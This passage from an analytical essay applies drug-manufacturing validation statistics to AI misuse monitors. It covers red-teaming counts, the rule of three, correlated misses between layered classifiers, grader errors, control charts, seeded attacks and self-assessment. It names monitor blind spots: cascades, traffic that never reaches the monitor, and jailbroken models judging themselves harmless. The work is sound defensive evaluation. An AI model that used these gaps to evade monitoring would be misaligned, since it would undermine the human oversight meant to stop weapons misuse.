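| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newest system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities and by far the lowest cost. Red-teamers worked on it for an estimated 1,736 hours and found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. They had found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the oldest system, after 27 hours on average, and one that did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

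The evidence that the newest system is better than the oldest is fairly good, but the table's counts of one, two and five leave confidence intervals too wide to rank the last three with much certainty. The researchers also changed the test between the second system and the third. They replaced four of the eight questions and gave the testers the old ones, with the scoring rubrics, for practice. They raised the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000, paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, and stopped deducting credits for each query.

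These changes probably improved the red-teaming, but they make the rates harder to compare. Practice questions should help attackers. Free queries could lower the rate even if the classifier didn't improve, because testers who pay nothing may send more attempts for each success. Smaller rewards for partial attacks may have led some people not to report the six-question jailbreaks that count as high-risk. The model behind the classifiers also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the switch to Opus 4 mattered much, since earlier work had found that the system's robustness depends largely on the classifiers.

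The choice of testers may matter more than any of this. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The system could therefore have passed a protocol that named only the bounty participants as testers, but would have failed one that named the experts.

### What shadow deployment can test

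Of all the published tests, Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment of the newest system comes closest to what the FDA means by normal operating conditions. The factory equivalent would be running a new production line next to the old one without selling the new line's tablets. The developer learns how the monitor behaves with real users, whether the servers can handle the load, and how much traffic the probe passes on, without refusing anyone an answer because of an untested classifier.

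The 0.05% figure also gives an approximate ceiling on the false positive rate. Anthropic has described the figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries. Since almost all traffic is harmless and some of the flags may have been correct, the true false positive rate should be about 0.05% or lower.

A shadow deployment provides almost no evidence about what a monitor misses, so a monitor that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. Shadow deployment also can't show how attackers will respond to a new monitor, because they don't see its decisions until it starts blocking. The protocol therefore has to consider shadow deployment results together with red-teaming results from the same version of the system.

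### The tested classifiers and the released ones

The testing described in Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025 did not meet this last condition. The large-scale human red-teaming had used earlier classifiers. The production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic wrote that there was "no guarantee" that the deployed system was equally robust.

Other things being equal, both differences would make the released system weaker, since smaller classifiers and higher thresholds tend to miss more attacks. The public challenge also concerned chemical weapons, while most of the tests before release concerned biology. This is like a drug maker qualifying one mixer and then selling tablets made in a smaller one. The FDA lets a company use credible experience with similar processes as supporting evidence, but it still expects data from commercial-scale batches of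 the process itself.

Anthropic did test the classifiers that were candidates for release. The candidate scored better than the earlier system on old bounty attacks, which suggests that better training had made up for its smaller size, at least against attacks the company already knew. Anthropic also applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions to produce 10,000 examples, and the candidate blocked 99.7% of them. It blocked everything from an internal trial on planning an attack, and 72.3% of a public set of virology questions that leaves out some clearly hazardous material.

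Three limitations weaken the 99.7% result. The 10,000 examples came from only 25 questions, with about 400 variants of each, so they contain much less information than 10,000 independent attacks would. For the robustness tests, Anthropic took the replies from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks also came from a fixed list of known techniques, so they couldn't be adapted when a classifier blocked them.

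People also attacked the candidate systems through the bug bounty and other red-teaming. They found several jailbreaks that extracted relevant information, though most of the answers were badly degraded. Anthropic reported finding effective fixes. This testing is the part that most resembles a qualification test, but the published version of the report omits the hours spent, the number of attempts, and how much of the testing Anthropic repeated after making the fixes.

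Anthropic had some excuse, because large red-teaming programmes take months and classifiers improve in the meantime. A company that insisted on testing the final version might be releasing an outdated one. But Anthropic could have run a smaller human test on the exact system it was about to release, with the number of hours and the pass criterion fixed beforehand. Even 300 hours on that system might have been more useful than another 3,000 on a different version.

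### Google and OpenAI in 2026

Google's general policies don't give enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct a test protocol for qualifying a monitor. Google (2026) describes "scaled evaluations and red teaming" of its models and products, and lists safety filters among its protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers how the company identifies capabilities that could pose severe risks and plans its mitigations. The Gemini probe study by Kramár and colleagues is more concrete. It reports error rates for a probe and a larger model working together, but these figures are for comparing designs rather than for qualifying a monitor.

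OpenAI published more about its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. OpenAI ran regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks to check that they still fail, and started a new wave of automated red-teaming. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

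The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are well designed in several ways. An attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half of the fixed prompts, which reduces the chance that Astra had learned to recognise one attacker's style. Other attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt within a set budget. This standard is severe, because a model that withstands each attempt 99% of the time would withstand all of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

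But OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in production. The results are useful evidence about the model's own refusals, but they don't qualify a monitor, just as testing a tablet's ingredients doesn't qualify the machine that inspects the tablets. The comparison with older models also needs care, because OpenAI had the attackers write the fixed prompts specifically to defeat those models.

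OpenAI has also had outsiders test its full safeguards. In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. Continuing testing should find more problems than a single test, but it doesn't by itself produce a pass-or-fail decision on a particular version before release.

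A bounty in spring 2026 came closer to testing the finished product. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The rules specified the model, the product (a desktop coding application), the number of questions and the definition of success. Testing was to run from 28 April to 27 July. The digest lists the model's system card on 23 April, so the model was probably already in use when testing began. If so, this resembled concurrent release, which a drug maker would have had to justify in its protocol by explaining why patients couldn't wait three months.

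## How much testing would show that a monitor almost never fails?

To show that its monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful exchanges, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 attacks in a row without a miss. Even that assumes an endless supply of realistic attacks and a perfect way to score the results, and real developers have neither. Drug makers often have to rule out much rarer events, and for some of these events they have stopped relying on tests of the product.

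### The rule of three

If a monitor misses each harmful exchange with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no misses can calculate how large p would have to be for that result to be surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this threshold is about 3/n.

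If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed 30 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 10%. A monitor needs about 300 trials without a failure to support an upper bound of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. Supporting the 1 in 10,000 bound takes about 47,000 trials if there is one failure and about 63,000 if there are two.

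A good monitor could easily fail such a test. One that misses 1 in 20,000 exchanges, half as many as the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 585,000. A plan that allows two misses in 63,000 trials gives the same assurance and passes the 1-in-20,000 monitor about 39% of the time. The developer has to choose the plan before testing starts, because adding trials after each miss until the total looks acceptable would give a bad monitor several chances to pass.

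In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object that the rule ignores what the tester already knows. They would start from a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. They also warn that using cautious upper bounds in later decisions can make those decisions worse. In medicine, a prior may well justify more optimism than the rule does, but for monitors it probably justifies less. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in all four generations of Anthropic's classifiers, so if they found none in a fifth, the developer should suspect that the red-teamers hadn't looked long enough.

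### Intervals for the published counts

The same reasoning works when the count isn't zero. If failures are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and an exact 95% interval contains every underlying rate that is plausible given the observed count. For a count of one, the interval for the expected number of failures is 0.025 to 5.57. The table applies this method to the red-teaming counts that Cunningham and colleagues published for the four generations.

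| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The newest system's interval covers most of the oldest system's, but two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so we need to test the difference directly. If the two systems were equally easy to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the newest, because it received 22% of their combined 893,000 attempts. The chance that at most one would turn up there is 0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13, or about 15%. Most researchers would not consider that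 enough to show that the newest system is harder to break. If the testers had made 300,000 attempts on it and still found only one vulnerability, that chance would have been just below 5%.

The comparison of jailbreaks that answered all eight questions is even weaker evidence that the newest system is better. Red-teamers found four in the oldest system and none in the newest, but this result would have a probability of about 37% if the systems were equally strong. The newest system may well be better, but the case for it depends heavily on other evidence, such as experiments where a probe and a classifier together let through fewer stored attacks than either did alone.

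Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because red-teamers learn from earlier attempts, so their attempts are not independent trials. The one vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find, so the early attempts probably had almost no chance of success and the later ones had a much better chance. Once someone has found a jailbreak, it may work nearly every time, but the table counts it only once. The number of attempts also depends on which participants are included. Cunningham and colleagues left out anyone who had 5% or less of their queries refused, since those people might have been using the free access for something else. That was sensible, but a different cut-off would have changed the rate for the same monitor.

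Automated attacks have a similar problem. Anthropic's 10,000 test examples were variants of 25 questions. If all the variants of each question gave the same result, the test would amount to 25 trials, and 25 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. The effective number of independent trials is presumably between 25 and 10,000, but estimating it requires knowing how closely the variants' results agree.

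The failure rate also depends on who is testing. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that experts assembled from the same pool. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains.

| Model | Universal, random search | Universal, expert-guided |
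|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Experts mostly improved attacks on the weak points that random search had already found, so a low-effort random test may still rank models correctly. But it gives a poor estimate of how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

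By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations means, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of all combinations would work. But the pool allows more than 100 million combinations, so more than 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues rightly report only a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the two models they couldn't break.

### How drug makers rule out a virus

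Makers of biological drugs grow them in living cells, which can carry viruses. Testing the finished product will usually miss a rare virus. If a liquid contains 100 infectious particles per litre, a one-millilitre sample will contain none about 90% of the time, and even at 1,000 particles per litre it will contain none 37% of the time.

Companies therefore rely on adding virus to a small copy of the process, one step at a time. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q5A(R2) Guideline on viral safety evaluation of biotechnology products* (2023) explains how to do this, and the FDA published the same guideline as *Q5A(R2) Viral Safety Evaluation of Biotechnology Products* (2024). Each step gets a reduction factor, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the amount of virus before the step to the amount after it. A step that leaves one particle in 10,000 has a reduction factor of 4. Because the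 factors are logarithms, adding them across successive steps is the same as multiplying the fractions of virus that survive each step.

In the guideline's worked example, the harvested liquid contains a million virus particles per millilitre, and one dose requires a litre of it, so the liquid for each dose starts with 10^9 particles. Together, the steps reduce that number by a factor of more than 10^15. The expected number left in each dose is therefore below 10^9 / 10^15, or less than one particle per million doses. To show that by testing the product, the company would have to test about 3 million doses and find no virus in any of them, and the testing would use up every dose.

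The European Medicines Agency sets conditions for this addition. It recommends two steps that work in different ways, such as a detergent that destroys a virus's fatty envelope and a filter that catches particles by size. An effective step generally has a reduction factor of at least 4, which the company should show in at least two independent experiments. Companies should normally ignore a factor below 1. They should also test at least three viruses with different characteristics, preferably ones that are hard to kill.

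The agency warns that adding the factors of steps with similar mechanisms may overestimate the total. Virus that survives one step may also be more resistant than average. Clumped particles, for instance, can withstand both heat and a range of chemicals. The laboratory's virus may behave differently from a natural contaminant.

### Adding up layers of monitors

A monitor's miss rate can be converted into a reduction factor. A monitor that misses 2% of harmful exchanges has a factor of 1.7, and one that misses 1 in 10,000 has a factor of 4. Sharma and colleagues published figures that allow a rough calculation. They replayed a random sample of red-teaming prompts and measured how often the attacks succeeded after adding each layer of protection.

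| Protection | Attack success | Reduction factor of the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% | 0.06 |
| Plus a classifier on prompts | 2% | 0.85 |
| Plus a classifier on replies | 0.5% | 0.60 |

The total is about 1.5, which means that one in 32 of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model still worked on the protected one. The starting figure is low, probably because many red-teamers had altered their questions so much that even an unprotected model didn't give a harmful answer. By the viral standard, each of these layers is too weak to count. But Sharma and colleagues tested the layers in combination on the same attacks, so the 0.60 already allows for attacks that fool both classifiers. A developer that measured each classifier alone and added the results would not account for those attacks and could overstate the total.

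Correlated errors can greatly increase how often two monitors miss the same harmful exchange. If each monitor misses 2% of harmful exchanges and their errors are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If the second monitor instead misses half of what the first one misses, both miss 1%, which is 25 times as much, and the second monitor contributes a log10 reduction factor of 0.3 instead of 1.7. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two monitors' misses raises the joint miss rate to about 0.24%, or about six times the independent figure.

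Some correlation is likely, because a request disguised well enough to fool one language model often fools another. Developers also tend to train their monitors on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier agreed less than two classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which compares the order in which two monitors rank the same exchanges. The probe and classifier are therefore the closest published equivalent to two viral clearance steps with different mechanisms.

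A rank correlation can't give the joint miss rate, though. It describes agreement over all the attacks, most of which at least one monitor catches. Two monitors could rank the easy attacks differently and still both miss the hardest few. The developer needs a simpler statistic, the share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses, with both set to their production thresholds.

To measure the fraction of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses, the developer could collect attacks that have already beaten the first monitor and give them to the second, just as a drug maker adds virus at each step. If the second caught all 60 attacks it was given, the rule of three would put that fraction below about 5%, and the joint miss rate below 0.1%. Testing the pair directly would take 3,000 attacks to reach the same bound. This method works only if the 60 attacks are typical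 of the first monitor's misses and the developer knows that monitor's 2% miss rate accurately. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. Ignoring shared misses makes the estimate too optimistic, and a developer that does both has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a cascade, in which the second monitor checks only what the first one escalates. In a drug factory, all the liquid goes through both steps, but in Anthropic's newest system, the larger classifier never receives an exchange that the probe has scored as safe. If the probe fails to escalate 0.5% of attacks, and the second stage misses 2% of those it receives, the system misses about 2.5% in total. To count two monitors as separate barriers, a developer has to pay to run both on every exchange,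 and let either one block an exchange on its own.

### The grader as a measuring instrument

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether an attack succeeded. With hundreds of thousands of attempts, developers leave most of the grading to a language model that gives answers points for detail. This grader needs validating as much as a drug company's laboratory tests do.

In Anthropic's first bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the programme's grader instead of getting around the classifiers. Some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out very long answers that collected points simply by being long. Such results make a monitor look worse than it is.

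Graders also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Two numbers describe these. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the grader recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. The success rate that it reports is then:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against 600 human labels and found a false-negative rate of 23.6% (sensitivity 76.4%) and a false-positive rate of 2.3% (specificity 97.7%). A grader with those error rates would produce the following results.

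| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 39% |

The monitor looks worse than it is when the true rate is below about 9%, because false positives outnumber false negatives, and better than it is when the rate is higher. At a true rate of 0.1%, nearly all the reported successes are grading errors. False negatives could also lower the count of universal jailbreaks. If they are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works every time would score about 76% on average, barely above the 75% that Timm and colleagues require, so some such jailbreaks could miss the threshold by chance.

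Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the same grader, a reported 5% becomes 3.6%. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. In one of their examples, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled answers. That precision would be adequate for a monitor that fails 30% of the time, but far too coarse for one that should fail 0.1% of the time.

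The correction can also go badly wrong. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and a small J magnifies every error in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used a language model to grade two other models' answers to biology exam questions. The grader's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one of the paper's comparisons, reusing error rates from one model's answers for another model made the corrected estimates favor the wrong model, with apparent confidence. Anthropic's four generations of classifiers guarded three models, so anyone comparing the classifiers should check the grader separately on each model's answers.

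Attacks make grading harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published safety graders with 6,642 human labels on answers that attacks had drawn from open models. On average, the graders did slightly better than chance. Combining them didn't help much, because they made the same mistakes. Three of the graders were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the others had misjudged. One kind of attack produces up to 10,000 answers per question, which gives a grader up to 10,000 chances to make a false positive. That attack looked strongest in one comparison, but was weakest after a correction for grading errors.

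These results probably exaggerate the problem for a frontier developer. The human labellers saw only answers that another grader had already marked as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy cases, and the four graders were older and smaller than the models a developer would use now. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) used a newer model as the standard for judging safety classifiers, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in another. The paper also rescored its main results against the human labels. This was sensible because a grader that disagrees with people on 7% or 8% of items can't establish by itself that a monitor's miss rate is below 1%.

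People can catch false positives fairly easily by reading every answer that the grader marks as a successful attack. False negatives are harder to find because they are mixed in with a huge number of attacks that really failed. Suppose a grader marks all 200,000 answers as harmless, and experts read a random 3,000 of them and agree every time. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the answers could still be harmful, which would mean up to 200 unnoticed successful attacks.

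## How would a monitor be checked during deployment?

Even a well-graded test before release covers only the attacks and traffic that exist when it is run. In the third stage of process validation, continued process verification, the FDA asks drug makers to collect data on their ingredients, part-finished material and finished product, and to have trained staff look for trends. It recommends that a statistician, or someone with similar training, design the plan.

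The plan has to guard against two mistakes. Staff can overreact to one odd result and adjust a machine that was working properly, which adds variation. They can also miss a slow drift because each day looks much like the day before. Drug makers therefore set alert limits and wider action limits. Staff look more closely when a result crosses an alert limit, and they have to investigate when it crosses an action limit.

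At first the company keeps sampling as heavily as it did during qualification. Once it has enough data to estimate normal variation, it can cut back to a level the statistics support. This could take a while for a monitor, because after 30 daily counts the true standard deviation could still plausibly be 20% smaller or 34% larger than the estimate.

### A control chart for flags

A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits calculated from its normal variation. Suppose a monitor handles a million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment of December 2025. It would average 500 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about √500, or 22, if the flags are independent. Alert limits two standard deviations from the average would be about 455 and 545. Action limits are usually set at three standard deviations, or about 433 and 567.

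| Flags in a day | Position on the chart | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 521 | Inside both sets of limits | None |
| 551 | Above the alert limit | Look for a product launch, a news event or one very busy account |
| 610 | Above the action limit | Investigate a possible attack campaign or a rise in false positives |
| 390 | Below the action limit | Check whether some traffic is bypassing the monitor or someone has changed the threshold |

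By chance alone, a count would cross an action limit about once a year and an alert limit about once every three weeks. That many false alarms seems tolerable, but real traffic probably varies more than this calculation assumes. Usage changes when students have exams or companies close for holidays, and a news story about a poisoning prompts thousands of innocent questions. If the underlying flag rate varies by 10% from day to day, the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 22 to about 55. A developer that kept the limits at 433 and 567 would then investigate false alarms on more than one day in five.

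It would do better to calculate the limits from the variation it observes, chart flags per million exchanges instead of raw counts, and compare Sundays with other Sundays. But with a standard deviation of 55, the action limits widen to about 336 and 664, which makes the chart much less sensitive to real changes.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is better at detecting slow drift because it adds up small departures that would look unremarkable on any single day. In the original example, the developer could subtract 511 from each day's count and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it became negative and investigating when it reached 112. If the average rose from 500 to 522 flags a day, the total would grow by about 11 a day and reach 112 in roughly ten days. The ordinary chart, with a similar number of false alarms, would take about six weeks on average to raise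 an alarm.

### Misses don't appear on the chart

Suppose that some users find a jailbreak that the monitor doesn't recognise, and use it 40 times a day. The monitor still flags about 500 exchanges a day, and the chart doesn't change because it counts only flagged exchanges. If the same users had previously tried 40 attacks a day that the monitor caught, the count would fall from 500 to 460, which is inside the limits and might be mistaken for an improvement. Sandoval and Topcu give the same warning about a classifier's block rate, since harmful exchanges that the classifier misses are counted as passed traffic.

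A drug maker can also learn about defects its tests missed from complaints, reports of side effects and feedback from production staff, all of which the FDA's guidance mentions. Complaints are much less useful for checking a monitor because they rarely reveal harmful requests it failed to block. A biologist may well complain when the monitor blocks a harmless question, but a person who gets forbidden help has every reason not to report it.

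A chart of flags also can't show traffic that never reaches the monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors could use Anthropic's models on its human feedback platforms, and a software setting intended for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for their conversations. Roughly 400,000 exchanges a day went unguarded, but a chart of flags could not have risen or fallen because of them, since this traffic was missing from the start.

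This kind of gap is fairly easy to look for. Drug makers compare the amount of material that goes into a process with the amount that comes out, and the FDA lists unusual yields among the signs of trouble. A developer could similarly compare the number of exchanges its models answer with the number its monitors score, for every product and every type of account. The two counts should match almost exactly, so even a small difference would justify an investigation. The first count would have to come from the model's servers, because the monitor's logs can't include traffic it never received.

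### Seeding known attacks

Developers can measure some misses by adding known harmful exchanges to live traffic. A drug laboratory similarly runs a sample of known strength alongside the real ones. If a developer sends 1,000 known attacks a day from test accounts, and the monitor missed 2% of such attacks during qualification, it should miss about 20 a day. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, so the upper action limit, three standard deviations above the expected number, is about 33 misses.

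If the miss rate doubled to 4%, the developer would have about an 85% chance of seeing more than 33 misses on the first day. A rise to 3% would take about four days to detect on average. A day with fewer than seven misses would fall below the lower limit, which might mean that the monitor had improved or that someone had trained it on the test attacks.

These limits assume that the developer draws a fresh 1,000 attacks each day from a much larger stock. If it sent the same 1,000 every day to a classifier that always gives the same text the same score, the same 20 would get through each time, and any change in the result would be a sign that something in the system was different. A fixed set is therefore good for catching a faulty server or an altered threshold, while a changing set is better for estimating the miss rate. A developer could reasonably use both. The developer would also have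 to keep the tests out of its ordinary chart, since the 980 flags on test attacks would swamp the 500 from real users.

Seeded tests can detect a decline in the monitor's performance only on attacks the developer already knows. In a related one-off test, Anthropic scored a classifier for nuclear weapons content on synthetic exchanges known to be harmful or harmless. The classifier caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Repeating such a test every day would show whether the classifier still caught the same kinds of exchange, but a new style of attack could defeat the classifier completely without changing the test result.

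Automated red-teaming may make it easier to keep the set of test attacks up to date. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. At that speed, a developer could add new attacks every week. It would be unwise to stop using human testers, though, because attacks from one system would still reflect that system's tendencies.

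### Reading what the monitor let through

A developer can have experts read a random sample of the exchanges that the monitor didn't flag. This can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for, but it is far too slow for very rare harms. If a harm occurs once in a million exchanges, a review of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of finding it. By the rule of three, the developer would need to review about 3 million exchanges, or 10,000 a day for 300 days, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

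The jailbreak that slips through 40 times a day is a more encouraging case. A random sample of 10,000 of the day's exchanges would contain 0.4 of them on average, so there is a 33% chance that it includes at least one. Daily reviews would find the jailbreak in about three days on average, if the reviewers recognised it. At a minute per exchange, reading 10,000 takes 167 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. A language model could do the first reading, but it could miss the jailbreak too.

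Finding no harm in 10,000 reviewed exchanges is also limited evidence, because the upper bound on the share of harmful exchanges is still 0.03%. At a million exchanges a day, that could mean 300 harmful ones daily.

Developers can improve the odds by reading the unflagged exchanges with the highest scores, where they expect to find misses. In a million exchanges, the top 10,000 make up about 1%. If half of all misses fell in that group, reading all of it would give a 50% chance of finding a harm that occurs once a day, compared with 1% for a random sample of the same size, but would leave the other half of the misses undetected. Sandoval and Topcu found that harmful items often get past a classifier with confident "safe" verdicts, whose scores carry little information about the error. A sensible plan would therefore reserve part of the reviewers' time for a purely random sample, which is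 the only part that gives a straightforward estimate of the overall miss rate.

Privacy limits how much traffic a developer can review, and some business customers require the developer to delete their conversations immediately. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for such customers that Anthropic released for public testing in November 2026. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic can therefore automatically monitor traffic it would otherwise not keep, but its staff would presumably still need the customer's cooperation to audit conversations at random.

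### What developers do now

No frontier developer appears to publish a control chart with preset limits for a monitor, but developers do collect much of the evidence that would accompany one. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes offline monitoring, a bug bounty and threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing elsewhere, such as sharing jailbreaks on forums). For Fable 5, Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, where security researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for review.

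A bounty report can prove that a weakness exists, but a month without reports may mean only that few people were looking, so it would help to know how many hours testers spent. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then puts the estimate into a quantitative model of how much an AI assistant would help people who want to cause harm. A developer could repeat the red-teaming every month and chart the hours needed. A drop from 100 hours to 30 for skilled testers would be a warning even if the number of flags had stayed at 500 a day. The monthly estimates would be noisy because each would be based on only a few successes.

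### Self-assessment

Anthropic has since added a second check on every conversation, in which Claude assesses the conversation itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to reflect on the conversation's safety. The model then writes a compact record, hidden from the user, that states whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, whether the model refused, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and the reason in one sentence.

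The method adds little computation because it reuses results the model still has in memory from processing the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model that works from written instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. They write that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. This is good evidence that the existing monitors were missing some misuse and that a second monitor was worth adding.

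A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, but offline the developer can manage it by grouping flags. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic does this every night for each organisation. Suppose 50,000 honest accounts each have 20 conversations a day, and the safety team looks only at accounts with at least three flags. If false flags were independent, about 50 honest accounts a day would reach that threshold, while an account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly be caught. In practice, a security company or a toxicology laboratory would attract false flags repeatedly, so the real number would be higher.

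#### Why agreement is not a miss rate

The 78% agreement figure leaves out every harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, so the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment misses could be higher or lower than 22%. Suppose a day's traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624. Its true miss rate is about 38% if it misses all of the other 200, and about 18% if it catches them all.

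The stronger classifier can also raise false alarms. If self-assessment correctly doesn't flag one of those conversations, that is counted as a miss.

凤凰网 reports that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments used in training, and that Claude can inherit its teacher's blind spots. If the reference classifier has similar blind spots, agreement between the two would look reassuring even on conversations where both are wrong. However, the same article reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of those harms barely fell. The method may therefore recognise kinds of misuse that are missing from a set of seeded tests.

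Reviewers can roughly estimate how many harmful conversations two monitors both miss by using a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologists mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose reviewers confirm 500 harmful conversations flagged by one monitor and 400 flagged by another, with 320 on both lists. The second monitor caught 64% of the conversations on the first monitor's list, so if the monitors err independently, it probably caught about 64% of all harmful conversations. That would make the total 400 / 0.64, or 625. The monitors found 580 between them, which leaves about 45 that both missed. The true number is higher if the monitors tend to miss the same conversations, as monitors trained by similar methods probably do. The estimate is still more useful than an agreement rate, because it includes conversations that neither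 monitor found.

#### Can a model that was fooled judge the conversation?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that gets a model to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. A small separate classifier understands less of the conversation but was not the jailbreak's target. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, which seems right.

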